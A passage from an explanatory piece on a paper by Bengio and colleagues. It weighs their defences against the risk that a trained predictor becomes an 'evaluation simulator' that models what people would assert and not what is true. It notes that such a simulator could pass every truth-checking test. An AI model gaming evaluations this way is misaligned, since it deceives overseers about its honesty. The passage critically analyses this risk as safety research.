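Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor has to state its intermediate assumptions in ordinary language and give each a probability. They also expect the predictor to adopt the literal meaning of "true", because one fact that explains what many different people say is simpler than a separate explanation for each claim. They accept that this only partly solves the problem. Their strongest defence is the requirement that only the posterior can achieve the lowest possible loss. If developers could build such a training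 objective, an evaluation simulator would have a higher loss than an honest predictor, and the impossibility theorem would not apply. But the paper does not give a complete training method that meets this requirement.

One suggested test of a trained predictor is to ask it for the probability that a claim is true and the probability that someone would assert it, then check whether the two answers differ when they should. Researchers can do this only where they already know the truth, and an evaluation simulator could pass every such test.
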